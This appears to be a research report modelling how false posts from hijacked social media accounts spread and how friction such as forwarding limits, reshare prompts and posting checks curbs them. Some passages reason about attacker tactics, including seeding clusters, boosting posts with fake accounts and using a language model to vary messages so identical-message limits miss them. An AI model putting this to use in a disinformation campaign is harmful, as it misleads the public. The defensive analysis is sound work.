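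This argument would fail if the newspaper's credibility carried over to reposts. A repost on X shows the original author's name, so Ben sees both the newspaper's name and Ana's. Suppose that the newspaper's name raises the later rate by a fifth, from 0.5% to 0.6%. The hijacked account's total then grows only modestly, from 200,000 exposures to 225,000. But if R was already 0.9, the same rise would push it to 1.08, and the cascade could keep growing. Credibility that lasts beyond the first step could therefore matter much more for a post that already almost spreads by itself. *Simulating Strategies for Defense Against Brand-Targeted Online Disinformation* (2026) cites research suggesting that trust passes along chains of people but weakens on the way.

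### When people need more than one source

In the independent cascade model, a single sender can be enough to get someone to pass a message on, but some decisions to share take more than one exposure. A resident may ignore one post about poisoned water but start telling others after seeing three.

Threshold models describe this kind of behaviour. In the version Watts studied, a person acts once a certain fraction of their neighbours (the people whose behaviour they can see) has acted. If the threshold is 18%, someone with five neighbours acts after one of them does (20%), while someone with six needs two. One person acting alone can start a large cascade only if the people who react to a single neighbour are connected to each other across the network.

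Watts found that large cascades need a moderate number of connections. If people have too few, the network falls into separate pieces, and if they have too many, almost everyone needs several active neighbours, so nearly every cascade dies at once. With an 18% threshold, large cascades occurred when people had between roughly one and six neighbours on average. Near the upper limit they were very rare but covered almost the whole network. In sparse networks, the best-connected account was far more likely than an average one to start a large cascade. This was not true in dense networks, where taking over a famous account would gain the attacker less than its follower count suggests.

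A fixed fraction fits social media poorly, because a user who follows 300 accounts would have to see the warning from 54 of them. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) point out that for an urban legend, the number of people who have told the story may matter more than the number who haven't. They use the term "complex contagion" for anything that a person adopts only after contact with two or more sources. One reason to wait for another source is that a surprising story seems less likely to be invented when different people tell it.

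The number of sources matters, not the number of exposures. If the hijacker posts the water warning five times from the newspaper's account, followers have still heard it from only one source. An attacker could make it look as if there were more sources by using fake accounts that reply claiming to feel ill, although nobody has tested how well such replies work.

Complex contagion makes a large account less useful. Centola and Macy argue that a hub, an account with very many connections, can't by itself convert followers who need confirmation from others. In one simulation, they gave some accounts enough influence to convince all their neighbours alone, but the contagion still spread poorly beyond those neighbours. This was partly because they kept average influence constant by making everyone else less persuasive.

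Spread also depends on the shape of the network. Suppose people stand in a ring and each is linked to the four nearest. One link to a distant part of the ring is enough to carry ordinary news there. But if each person needs two sources, it takes three links between the same two neighbourhoods, and these seldom form by chance. Complex contagions, which need more than one source, therefore travel best through clusters of people who mostly know one another.

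Later work found that clusters help less often than this suggests. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) reports that if people occasionally act below their threshold, links to distant people again speed up the spread. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, simulated people who act at a low rate until they have heard from a set number of neighbours and at a higher rate after that. They compared clustered networks with random ones with the same number of neighbours per person. Even under the most favourable conditions, the clustered networks outperformed the random ones by at least 5% in only 22% of the combinations of rates they tried. Clusters helped mainly when people almost never acted on one source and almost always acted on several.

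Resharing meets only half of that condition. Few people reshare a post after seeing it once, but someone who has seen it from three friends is still far from certain to reshare it. The type of post may also matter. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) cites research finding that political hashtags need reinforcement from several people, while more ordinary content often spreads after a single exposure. So a call to join a protest would probably need several sources, while an urgent warning from a newspaper might need only one.

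### Several small accounts or one large one

Hijackers often end up with accounts in the same social circle, because takeovers spread between people who follow one another. Suppose an attacker holds ten accounts with 200 followers each and posts the warning from all of them.

If the ten sets of followers don't overlap, 2,000 people see the warning once, and at 0.5% about ten of them reshare it. If all ten accounts have the same 200 followers, each follower sees it from all ten. If each exposure has an independent 0.5% chance of leading to a reshare, 4.9% of the 200 reshare it, again about ten people. The overlap hardly changes the number of reshares, but 1,800 fewer people see the warning.

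Reinforcement changes this result. If 20% of the followers reshared the warning because they saw it from ten people they know, the cluster would produce 40 reshares, four times as many as the scattered accounts. The hijacked newspaper would still produce 500, while the cluster would produce only 200 even if everyone in it reshared the warning.

The cluster produces more initial reshares than the newspaper only if fewer than one in 2,500 (0.04%) of the newspaper's followers would reshare after seeing the claim only from the newspaper. That is most plausible for actions that are risky or embarrassing, such as joining a dangerous protest or endorsing an investment. A cluster also better suits an attacker who wants to influence one group, such as the parents at a school, few of whom may follow the newspaper.

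The warning may spread quickly inside a cluster and still not get out, because the first resharers mostly show it to the same 200 people. *Influence maximization under limited network information* (2022) notes that seeding a cluster may work badly when clusters have few links between them. According to *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025), neighbouring seeds can set off a fast local cascade in a threshold model, while scattered seeds may start several weaker ones at once. If people need two or three sources, an attacker with 30 accounts might therefore do best with ten groups of three, each in a different circle of friends. This is an inference from the models, and no known study has tested it with hijacked accounts.

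### What the models leave out

The formula ignores feed ranking, since it counts every follower of the seed as an exposure and treats k as fixed. In Li and Gao's data, the median was 194 followers per author but only 17 views per post. If only a tenth of each seed's followers saw its post, every total in the example would fall to a tenth and the ratios would stay the same. The ratios would change if ranking favoured one account over another.

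Feed ranking could help either sender. According to Li and Gao, X's feed draws about half of its candidate posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and scores each candidate by the replies, retweets, likes and other reactions it is likely to get. A hijacked account whose followers respond quickly could reach many people beyond those followers, so credibility would increase spread more than the formula implies. But if the feed showed the new stranger's post to 2,000 people, its expected exposures would rise from 12 to about 2,400, and the newspaper's lead in exposures would fall from roughly 17,000 times to 83 times. People who see a post this way don't get it through a friend, so the first-step argument doesn't apply to them.

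The formula also counts exposures rather than people. Ben may see the warning from Ana, from a cousin and from the newspaper itself, so 200,000 exposures could mean far fewer than 200,000 people. Users' attention is also limited. Gleeson and colleagues found that the Twitter data fitted the independent cascade model less well than a model in which a user's chance of resharing a post is inversely proportional to the number of accounts they follow. Under that rule, a user who follows 2,000 accounts is a tenth as likely to reshare the warning as one who follows 200.

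Finally, the rates never change, although they should drop once people learn that the account was hijacked. Half of the newspaper's 200,000 exposures come from the original post, a quarter from the first round of reshares and an eighth from the second. If a denial stopped all resharing after the first round, it would prevent only a quarter of the exposures. A prompt that makes people less likely to reshare would reduce the later exposures but not the initial 100,000. After the newspaper regains control of the account, followers who were misled may also hesitate to reshare its posts.

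## What real cascades and simulations show about who starts them

The branching formula predicts that a hijacked newspaper account will get thousands of times as many exposures as a new account, but it relies on assumed reshare rates. Researchers have traced millions of real cascades back to the accounts that started them, and these data can be used to check those assumptions. None of the datasets records which of those accounts were hijacked, so any conclusions about hijackers must be inferred from cascades that other people started.

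### How well the seed predicts the cascade

Most posts are never reposted, whoever writes them. Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues (2011), in *Everyone's an Influencer*, tracked 74 million links that 1.6 million Twitter users posted over two months in 2009. They counted a repost each time someone posted a link after an account they followed had done so. The median cascade contained only the original post, and the average contained 1.14 posts, or about one repost for every seven original posts. The longest chains reached nine generations. Goldstein, Watts and Goel (2012), in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, compared seven online settings, including communications platforms and networked games, and found very similar patterns across them.

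These figures imply a lower reproduction number (R) than the newspaper example assumed. If every post, original or reshared, causes the same average number of reposts, the average cascade has 1/(1 − R) posts, so an average of 1.14 posts implies an R of about 0.12. Gleeson and colleagues found 0.46 and 0.90, but they left out posts that nobody retweeted. With an R of 0.12, the hijacked newspaper's total would fall from 200,000 exposures to about 157,000, and nearly two-thirds of those would come from the original post. Even 0.12 may be too high, because people who follow each other sometimes find the same link independently.

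Bakshy and Hofman's team then tried to predict which users would start large cascades. They trained a model on the first month and tested it on the second. It sorted users by only two attributes, how many followers they had and how often their direct followers had reposted their earlier links. The model predicted cascades of about ten posts for the highest group, whose earlier links had averaged at least six direct reposts, and barely more than one post for the lowest group.

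A hijacker takes over both attributes along with the account. The second is less useful than it looks, because the owner earned those reposts partly by choosing good links. The researchers also paid people to rate the content, and links rated more interesting or more positive were more likely to spread.

The predictions were unreliable for individual users and links. The largest cascades usually came from people with many followers and a strong record of past influence, but large cascades are so rare that most such people don't start one. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that a marketer should spread the risk by seeding many people. They calculated that people of average or below-average influence would often be the best value, depending on what it costs to find and pay them.

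Stealing an account takes effort, but the hijacker doesn't have to pay its owner. One phishing kit that captures hundreds of ordinary accounts might suit a hijacker for the same reason that ordinary users suit a marketer. A hijacker also has less need for a large cascade, because a post can deceive people who read it without reposting it. The study counted reposts and had no data on views, so a newspaper post that 60,000 people read and nobody reposted would count as a cascade of one.

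Accounts with almost no followers sometimes start sizeable cascades. *#DebateNight* (2018) examined tweets about the first 2016 US presidential debate and found that 55% of users never started a cascade. But one account with two followers posted a tweet that was retweeted 18 times, and another with no followers started a cascade of 58. Both ranked in the top 1% for influence, so that bar was low. Half of the accounts in both the bottom 1% for followers and the top 1% for influence had since been suspended or looked strongly automated. Some of their retweets may therefore have come from other accounts under the same control.

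### Broadcasts, chains and false news

Goel and colleagues studied a billion Twitter cascades of news stories, videos, images and petitions, and found that popular items grew through broadcasts, chains and almost every mixture of the two. But structural virality, the average number of steps between accounts in a cascade, was typically low regardless of the cascade's size.

These low values at every size suggest that large cascades normally depend on at least one account with a big audience, whether it posts the item first or reshares it later. They are hard to reconcile with long chains of reshares between ordinary users. If the number of reshares each post causes varied only by chance, following the Poisson distribution, the average number of steps between accounts in a cascade of 1,000 posts from a small account would be nearly 40. For the hijacked newspaper's 1,000 reshares, half of them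 made directly from the original post, the average would be about four.

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that the shape of a cascade might give away a false story. It traced how stories that fact-checkers had judged true or false spread on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. The false ones spread faster, reached more people and travelled through longer chains. People who spread false stories also had fewer followers on average than people who spread true ones, so a large audience does not explain the difference.

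Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the same data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*. Larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader because they contain more reshares, so the researchers compared true and false cascades of equal size, and nearly all the differences in shape disappeared. When they applied the same method to Goel and colleagues' data, the differences in shape between videos, images, news and petitions remained.

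The branching model explains why size can account for everything. Take a cascade of n posts, and let c be the number of direct reshares that a given post receives. If those numbers follow the Poisson distribution, the probability of one particular tree is

e^(−R × n) × R^(n − 1) ÷ (the product of c! over all the posts)

The first two factors are the same for every tree with n posts, and only they contain R. R therefore does not change the relative odds of a wide tree and a deep one among cascades of equal size. A more contagious story has a higher R and produces more large cascades, but its cascades have the same mix of shapes as other cascades of their size.

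On this reading, false stories spread further mainly because people were more willing to reshare them. Verdolotti, Luceri and Giordano (2025), in *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior*, cite a study consistent with this, in which users adopted low-credibility content after fewer exposures than high-credibility content.

A cascade that starts from a hijacked newspaper account is wide and shallow, because the first post reaches far more people than any later one. The newspaper's true stories spread the same way, so a platform that looked for the deep, branching cascades associated with false news would miss the water warning. A post that spread in long chains would be unusual for this account.

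### Accounts that push a post together

An attacker can add fake accounts that reshare the hijacked account's post as soon as it appears. Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of this kind of resharing in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*. They collected 11 million tweets about the 2019 British general election and compared accounts by the tweets they had retweeted, giving more weight to obscure tweets. They labelled accounts in the most similar 1% of pairs as coordinated, which gave 1,192 of the 205,277 retweeters. The researchers then reconstructed the 49,331 cascades in which a coordinated account had retweeted somebody outside the group.

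| Average per retweeter | Coordinated | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from the original post | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| Delay before retweeting | 259 minutes | 354 minutes |
| Direct reshares by others | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Coordinated accounts joined earlier, closer to the source, and brought in slightly more people. They made up a large share of the accounts in small cascades but only a small share of those in big ones. The researchers infer that coordination helps start engagement, while the later, deeper spread depends on ordinary users. Coordinated accounts could still matter a great deal in individual cascades. In one with 911 accounts, 108 were coordinated, and 82% of the other participants had joined through a chain that included at least one of them. But removing the coordinated accounts did not generally make a cascade collapse.

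The inference about early and late stages is plausible but indirect. A group of 1,192 accounts cannot make up more than 12% of a cascade with 10,000 participants, so its share has to fall as cascades grow. To allow for chance, the researchers compared the real cascades with versions in which they shuffled the labels. The comparison doesn't show whether the coordinated accounts caused the early engagement or chose posts that were already popular. Twitter's data also did not show whose retweet each person saw, so the researchers assumed it was the most recent one from an account the person followed.

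Cinelli and colleagues also report that as coordinated accounts made up more of a cascade, the share of links joining a coordinated account to an outsider rose to about 50% and then levelled off. They conclude that adding coordinated accounts beyond half the cascade brings no benefit. The levelling off may be partly arithmetic. If a fraction x of the accounts is coordinated and links form at random, the share of links between coordinated accounts and outsiders is 2x(1 − x), which peaks at 50% when x is one half.

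Coordination does not necessarily mean deception, because party activists and fans also retweet the same things, and the method cannot distinguish them from an attacker's accounts. The delays averaged more than four hours, which suggests ordinary campaign habits, since so long a delay would be useless to someone exploiting a hijacked account. Twitter, for example, suspended the Associated Press's account about 15 minutes after the false tweet.

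If the inference holds, fake accounts would boost early resharing most when the hijacked account has few followers. The newspaper gets 500 early reshares on its own, so 50 fake ones would add only 10%. A hijacked private account with 90 followers will usually get none, so the same 50 would make up all of its early reshares.

Verdolotti and colleagues reach a compatible result by ranking the users who did most to spread links to low-credibility news sites. Users whose original posts regularly went viral ranked highest, while frequent resharers and coordinated accounts became more important further down. The ranking relies on past behaviour, so it would not include an honest newspaper's account before someone hijacked it.

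### Impostors and open propaganda

An attacker can also win trust slowly, by posing as a member of the group it wants to deceive. *(Dis)Information Wars* (Casillas, Farboodi and colleagues, 2024), a Brookings Institution working paper, studies this tactic on Farsi-language X. It uses an archive of nearly all Farsi posts from September 2019 to March 2023, a period that includes the protests after the death of Mahsa Amini, a young woman arrested by Iran's morality police. Impostor accounts first posted in support of the protesters and gained followers among them, then posted false stories. Other accounts openly supported the government.

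The researchers chose eight rumours that had spread widely before someone publicly refuted them. They took the first 5% of accounts to post about each rumour and checked them by hand for signs of an impostor, such as copying the same text word for word. They then trained a statistical classifier on these accounts, along with known propagandists and ordinary users. It correctly classified about 95% of the accounts not used in training. It labelled 348,086 of the 1.77 million active accounts "unsafe", a group that includes real users who unknowingly helped spread false stories.

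Finally, they calculated how much of each rumour's recorded spread would have remained if X had blocked one group or the other.

| Change in the rumour's spread | Unsafe accounts blocked | Propaganda accounts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users who posted or engaged | −40.6% | −3.3% |
| Estimated views by ordinary users | −84.1% | −1.8% |
| Estimated views by ordinary users of posts from other ordinary users | −42.0% | −1.5% |

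Several things besides trust contribute to this contrast. The unsafe group makes up a fifth of all active accounts and is defined partly by having spread false stories, so blocking it was bound to have a large effect. The rumours also aimed to discredit the protesters, in some cases by accusing the government of murders that had not happened, and open supporters of the government had little reason to repeat those accusations. X did not supply view counts for these posts, so the researchers estimated views from follower numbers.

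In a second simulation, X showed users each account's probability of being unsafe instead of blocking it. Estimated views by ordinary users fell by 82.2%, nearly as much as with blocking. This estimate depends on the untested assumption that an ordinary user who sees a score of 70% will reshare the post only 30% of the time.

The follower network gives better evidence about trust. Casillas and colleagues found that propaganda accounts mostly followed and reposted one another, while unsafe accounts and ordinary users were closely connected. The impostors had to build those connections by posting what protesters wanted to read. Someone who hijacked a real protester's account would have them immediately, although the study includes no known hijackings.

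### Simulating a feed that attackers have infiltrated

Researchers usually rely on simulation because observational data cannot show what would have happened if an attacker had behaved differently, and deliberately spreading falsehoods to find out would be unethical. In *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) built SimSoM, a model in which many posts compete for space in people's feeds. The independent cascade model follows one post at a time and ignores this competition.

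The simulated users sit on a real follower network of 10,006 Twitter accounts, each with about 180 followers on average. Every feed holds the 15 most recent posts from the accounts its owner follows. At each step, a user does one of two things with equal probability:

- write a new post, which goes into the feeds of the user's followers;
- reshare a post from the feed, chosen with probability proportional to its appeal × its engagement × its recency.

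Engagement is the number of times the user's contacts have shared the post, and recency declines with time. Each post also has a quality score, which represents properties such as accuracy. Quality does not affect what people reshare, so an appealing false post can get more reshares than a true one.

The researchers then added about 500 attacker accounts that post only content of zero quality. The attackers have three tactics. Infiltration is measured by the probability that any given real user follows any given attacker. Deception is measured by the probability that an attacker's post has the highest possible appeal. Flooding means sharing a post many times, which raises its apparent engagement. The researchers compared the average quality of the posts in real users' feeds with that in a simulation without attackers.

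| Tactic | Average quality remaining |
|---|---|
| Infiltration of 10% | Less than half |
| Maximum deception, infiltration of 1% | About 70% |
| 64-fold flooding, infiltration of 1% | Less than 70% |
| Infiltration of 10% with maximum deception or 64-fold flooding | 40% |
| All three at their highest settings | 30% |

Of the tactics tested, infiltration did the most damage. At 10% infiltration, each attacker has about 1,000 real followers, and a typical user follows about 50 attackers alongside 180 genuine accounts. Making posts irresistible mattered less, which fits the evidence that AI-written messages add less to a hijacking than the hijacked account does. But the comparison depends on the range the researchers tested for each tactic. Nobody knows how a setting like "maximum deception" corresponds to what a language model can write.

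A hijacked account already has followers, so it would enter SimSoM already infiltrated. This is an inference, because the model's attackers are all fake accounts. An attacker who stole 500 accounts with an average of 180 followers each would start with an infiltration of about 1.8%, because 180 followers are 1.8% of the network. That is almost twice the model's default, and the attacker would not have to persuade anyone to follow the accounts.

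One hijacked newspaper account would barely change average feed quality. Even if every user followed it, each would have only one bad source, the same number as with 500 fake accounts at an infiltration of 0.2%. But average quality measures long-running pollution, and one false warning about tap water could do harm without changing the average.

Truong and colleagues also found that attackers did less damage when their followers were mainly influential users than when they were a random selection. Low-quality posts piled up in the same few feeds and competed with one another, leaving other users relatively untouched. This doesn't show that hijacking a famous account is a poor tactic, because the simulated attackers persuaded influential people to follow them, whereas a hijacker posts as the influential person. The model also suggests that networks with hubs are more vulnerable to attackers.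 When the researchers rewired the links to remove the hubs, quality fell less, while removing the clusters made no significant difference.

SimSoM also counts exposures, which platforms rarely release. There were roughly ten times as many exposures as reshares, but exposures grew more slowly. A tenfold increase in reshares came with about 6.3 times as many exposures for attackers' posts and about 3.6 times as many for ordinary users' posts. The branching formula assumes that each reshare shows the post to the same number of new people, so it probably overstates the later exposures of large cascades. As cascades grow, reshare counts also understate the reach of attackers' posts more than that of genuine posts.

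The model leaves out recommended posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which exaggerates the importance of followers and therefore a hijacker's advantage. Users in the model never unfollow anyone or learn that an account is malicious, and a single exposure is always enough to prompt a reshare. The simulated attackers' cascades are larger than genuine ones, as Vosoughi and colleagues found for false news. This match is modest support for the model, because the researchers chose the distribution of appeal to reproduce the realistic pattern of a few viral posts among many ignored ones.

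### Language models as simulated users

SimSoM's simulated users all follow the same formula, which does not process the text of posts. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly replaced such formulas with language models, which can respond to a post's wording and sender.

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how many endorsements a model needs before it accepts a claim. They told the model how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, then asked whether it would adopt or decline the belief. For a plausible forecast, the threshold at which adoption became more likely than not was 3 peers when they were experts and 9.4 when they were unreliable, so one expert endorsement counted about as much as three unreliable ones.

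This resembles a sender effect, but the size of the gap depends on the instructions. Models told to be credulous accepted even implausible forecasts from a single peer, and models told to be sceptical accepted nothing. The researchers tested only two small open models, both released in 2024, and did not compare the models' thresholds with those of people.

They also connected 30 of these agents in a network and started some of them with the belief. The belief reached an average of 67% of agents in a clustered network and 43% in a random one. These agents met the strict condition under which Wan and colleagues found that clusters help, but people deciding whether to reshare a post generally do not.

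Banerjee and Moghaddas then added agents that would never give up the belief, and later removed them. Once the whole group had accepted a claim, it kept believing it without them. The effect was strongest for the least plausible claims, which had needed the most pressure to establish. If people behaved the same way, deleting a hijacker's post would do little to change the minds of those who had already accepted it, though agents reasoning about the weather are weak evidence for that.

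*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated cascades among 1,000 agents, each deciding whether to share a post whenever another account it followed had shared it. It started each post from 12 different numbers of seed accounts and repeated each case 100 times. Both the final size of a cascade and the number of seeds needed for a large one varied strongly with the content of the post and the structure of the network, so a single figure for how many accounts an attacker must hijack would mean little. The agents had no memory of their earlier decisions, so one that had rejected a post twice would consider it afresh the third time.

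Few of these simulations have been tested directly against human cascades. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) reports such a test, using real hateful and harmless cascades. The researchers gave each agent a real user's position in the follower network and a profile based on that user, including community, stance and past engagement with toxic posts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then estimated the probability that the user would reshare a given post.

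Among the models that used individual profiles, the language-model agents came closest to the structural virality of the real hateful cascades and were the only ones that distinguished hateful content from harmless content. A simpler statistical model better reproduced how toxic users clustered, because the researchers had built that pattern into it. The averages cover only three hateful cascades, so another three could change the ranking.

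No model in the test could reproduce the size of the hateful cascades. Even when the researchers made every exposed user reshare, the simulated cascades reached only 8% to 24% of the real size, compared with 87% for the harmless cascade. The follower links in the data evidently did not reach most of the people who had spread the hateful posts. These people may have found the posts through search, recommendations or accounts the researchers had not recorded. The team therefore scored the models on measures that do not depend on size.

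A simulation that misses most of the resharers cannot estimate how many people a hijacked account's post would reach. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) criticises earlier studies of language-model agents for relying on small or partial samples, including work on Chirper.ai, a social network whose users are all language models. Agents are more useful for comparing two versions of the same post in the same network, such as one from a newspaper and one from a stranger, but none of these four studies ran that comparison.

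## Friction on posting and on resharing

Friction is a deliberate delay, prompt or limit that makes posting or resharing slightly harder. A platform can apply it to posting, for instance by requiring the newspaper's account to log in again before the water warning goes out, or to resharing, when Ana and others want to pass the warning on. Platforms have mostly tried friction on resharing, and nearly all the evidence is about that kind.

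### How much resharing friction can do

In the worked example, the hijacked newspaper's warning gets 200,000 exposures, half of them directly from the original post. Suppose a prompt makes everyone 20% less likely to reshare. The newspaper's followers then produce 400 reshares rather than 500, and R falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The cascade formula gives 100,000 + 400 × 100 / (1 − 0.4), or about 167,000 exposures, 17% fewer than before.

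The same prompt reduces the total far more when a post is close to spreading by itself. If each reshare reached 180 people, R would be 0.9 and the total would be 1,000,000. Cutting reshare rates by 20% would lower R to 0.72 and the total by 64%, to about 357,000, because the cut applies again at every round of resharing.

When the newspaper's followers reshare at the same rate as everyone else, the formula simplifies to F / (1 − R). The table uses it to compare three cuts that correspond to real tests: adverts on Facebook (2.6%), survey experiments (10%) and a change to Twitter's retweet button (20%).

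| Fall in reshare rate | R = 0.2 | R = 0.5 | R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2.6% | 124,000 (−1%) | 195,000 (−3%) | 810,000 (−19%) |
| 10% | 122,000 (−2%) | 182,000 (−9%) | 526,000 (−47%) |
| 20% | 119,000 (−5%) | 167,000 (−17%) | 357,000 (−64%) |

Estimates of R that include posts nobody reshared are low, about 0.12 on Twitter and 0.2 on Facebook. Even the strongest of these friction measures would therefore remove only a few percent of exposures to an ordinary broadcast from a large account.

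If R starts at 1.2, a 20% cut takes it to 0.96, and the cascade cannot keep growing. A 10% cut leaves it at 1.08 and lowers the chance that a single reshare takes off from 31% to about 14%, which would stop many cascades from small accounts. The newspaper would still start with 450 reshares, so its cascade would almost certainly take off.

### Checks on the account that posts

Friction on the posting account can prevent the whole cascade, including the first 100,000 exposures. A check that stopped half of all hijackers would halve expected exposures whatever the value of R. When R is 0.5, a platform would have to stop all resharing to get the same reduction.

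A platform could ask users to prove their identity again before an unusual post to a large audience. No known trial measures how many hijackings such checks stop, so we can only infer their value from how past hijackings happened. A check might have stopped the false Associated Press tweet, but a code sent by text message would not have stopped the SEC's hijackers, who controlled the phone number. The check also has to cover posts from authorised apps, which can publish without a new login and carried most of the spam that Thomas and colleagues found.

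A delay gives the account's owner time to cancel a false post. Staff at the SEC and AP both raised the alarm within about 15 minutes, so if the platform had held each post for 20 minutes and alerted the owner at once, staff could perhaps have cancelled it before anyone saw it. However, those posts were public, and only people who received the alert would see a held post. An attacker who had changed the account's email address and phone number might receive the alert instead.

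Requiring a second person to approve posts forces an attacker to compromise two people, which is harder but possible. The attackers who phoned Twitter's staff in 2020 tricked four employees. A second approver is easy for a newsroom to find but not for a person with 90 followers. Neither a posting delay nor a second approver would have helped much against the Twitter attackers if the company's internal tools had let them turn the protection off.

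A rule for posts to large audiences would also miss private messages. A hijacker could message each of the cousin's 90 contacts, and a limit on identical messages would no longer catch this, since a language model can word each one differently for a few cents. A limit on the number of new conversations per hour would still work, though it would also slow someone sending wedding invitations.

### Forwarding limits

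WhatsApp can't check the content of messages because it encrypts them, so it limits forwarding instead. It reduced the number of chats to which a user can forward a message at once from 256 to 20, and then to five. WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* announced the test of the five-chat limit in India, where people forwarded more than anywhere else. Since April 2020, users have been able to forward a message to only one chat at a time if it has already been forwarded many times.

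WhatsApp's own figures suggest a large effect. Gadgets 360 reported that an earlier five-chat limit cut forwarding by 25% worldwide. According to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020), the number of highly forwarded messages fell by 70% within two weeks of the one-chat limit. Neither report describes a control group. The figures also count only messages that the app recognises as forwarded, and users can copy and paste text into as many chats as they like.

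An independent study, *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024), found the limits easy to circumvent. It analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public groups that discussed politics in Brazil. Of the duplicate copies of content that WhatsApp had marked as forwarded many times, 59% lacked the mark, so the 70% drop probably overstates the fall in actual spread.

*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) simulated WhatsApp's forwarding limits. The researchers joined 6,470 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and linked any two groups that shared a member. In the simulation, a false message started with one random user, and each person who decided to pass it on could send it to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups. Low limits slowed the spread by a factor of ten or more, but a highly contagious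 message still reached the whole network. Because a group can have up to 256 members, a user limited to five groups can still reach over a thousand people.

Slowing a message can still reduce its reach, because people lose interest. About 80% of the images in the groups circulated for no more than two days. A simulated message with a limited lifetime reached more than half of users if it lasted 100 steps and nearly all of them if it lasted 150. A delay also leaves more time for a denial. Suppose that each round of resharing the water warning takes ten minutes and the newspaper's denial stops all resharing after half an hour. Three rounds would produce 187,500 exposures. If friction stretched each round to 30 minutes, there would be only one round, and the total would be 150,000.

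*Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) analyses more recent data. About 3,500 people in Uttar Pradesh, India, donated messages from 5,953 groups, covering October 2023 to June 2024, when the forwarding limits were in force. A fact-checker labelled the content that the app had marked as forwarded many times. The researchers saw only a sample of groups, so they estimated the full shape of each cascade from when its message appeared in those groups.

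| Type of message | Groups reached from each group | Steps from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 3.68 | 4.86 |
| Harmless, forwarded many times | 3.47 | 4.77 |
| Unlabelled, mostly ordinary | 2.85 | 4.50 |

Small differences in this table have large effects. Raising 3.68 to the power of 4.86 gives about 560 groups at the final step, compared with about 110 for an unlabelled message. Liu and colleagues estimate that harmful messages, which also include hate speech and propaganda, reached about five times as many people as normal ones. Part of this gap arises because the labelled harmful content came only from messages that had already spread widely. Harmful messages reached nearly twice as many people as harmless messages that had also spread widely.

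The limits did not prevent wide forwarding, but these figures don't measure how far the messages would have spread without them. The figures also suggest that friction matters more for WhatsApp messages than for a newspaper's public post. If each group passed misinformation to 20% fewer groups, the number of groups reached at the final step would fall by about two-thirds.

The forwarding limits do little to stop a hijacker's own first message. According to Haslam's *WhatsApp is limiting how people forward messages to each other*, a later rule applied only to messages that someone had already forwarded. Melo and Vieira's team note that users could send a new message to a broadcast list of 256 contacts. A hijacker could therefore write to all 90 of the cousin's contacts without forwarding anything.

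### Capping the length or the width of sharing

*Learning through the Grapevine* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2018) gives a theoretical reason for limiting forwards. People often distort what they pass on. For example, one tweet announced a "street style shooting" for an advertisement at Oxford Circus in London, and within minutes other users were warning of a shooting in progress.

In their model, the truth is either yes or no. Each person passes on what they hear with probability p, and at each step a "yes" may turn into a "no" or the reverse, at rates that can differ. The distortions build up with distance. Suppose that 20% of messages survive each step, and that 10% of messages flip in one direction and 3% in the other. M is 1 minus both error rates, or 0.87. Messages are then more likely to be true than false, whichever answer is correct, if they have travelled fewer than

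T* = (log 0.5 + log(1 − 0.03/0.10)) / log 0.87 ≈ 7.5 steps.

A platform that can't track how far a message has travelled can limit how many people each user forwards it to. This reduces the share of messages that come from far away. In the example, people can expect to receive more true messages than false ones if the average number of forwards is below

d* = (1 − 2 × 0.10) / (0.2 × 0.87) ≈ 4.6.

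Jackson and colleagues conclude that a platform should cap the distance if it can, and otherwise the number of forwards.

Their argument depends on the original messages being more accurate than the copies. When a hijacker writes the original, even a perfect copy is false, and readers closest to the source see the falsehood unaltered. A cap on distance would then only reduce the number of exposures. Capping the water warning at one round of resharing would cut the total from 200,000 to 150,000, but a four-round cap would cut it by only 3%. With R at 0.9, a four-round cap would cut the total by 59%.

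### Prompts before resharing

On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter began prompting people who pressed the retweet button to add a comment, which turned the retweet into a "quote tweet". Twitter (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets rose by 26%. Because quote tweets were much less common than retweets, total sharing still fell by 20%. The company dropped the prompt on 16 December because the comments added little. Of the additional quote tweets, 45% contained a single word and 70% had fewer than 25 characters.

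The change applied to everyone during an unusual period, so the news itself could explain part of the 20% fall. In *Sharing News Left and Right*, Ershov and Morales (2024) examined the change using more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets. They also found a significant fall in sharing, which was larger for left-wing outlets than for right-wing ones. The prompt evidently reduced the sharing of ordinary news.

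Twitter also used a more targeted prompt, which warned people before they shared a tweet it had labelled as disputed. The Independent reported that quote tweets of the labelled posts fell by an estimated 29%, partly because of this prompt. A platform can only show such a warning once it has identified a post as doubtful, which it normally hasn't done in the first minutes of a hijacking.

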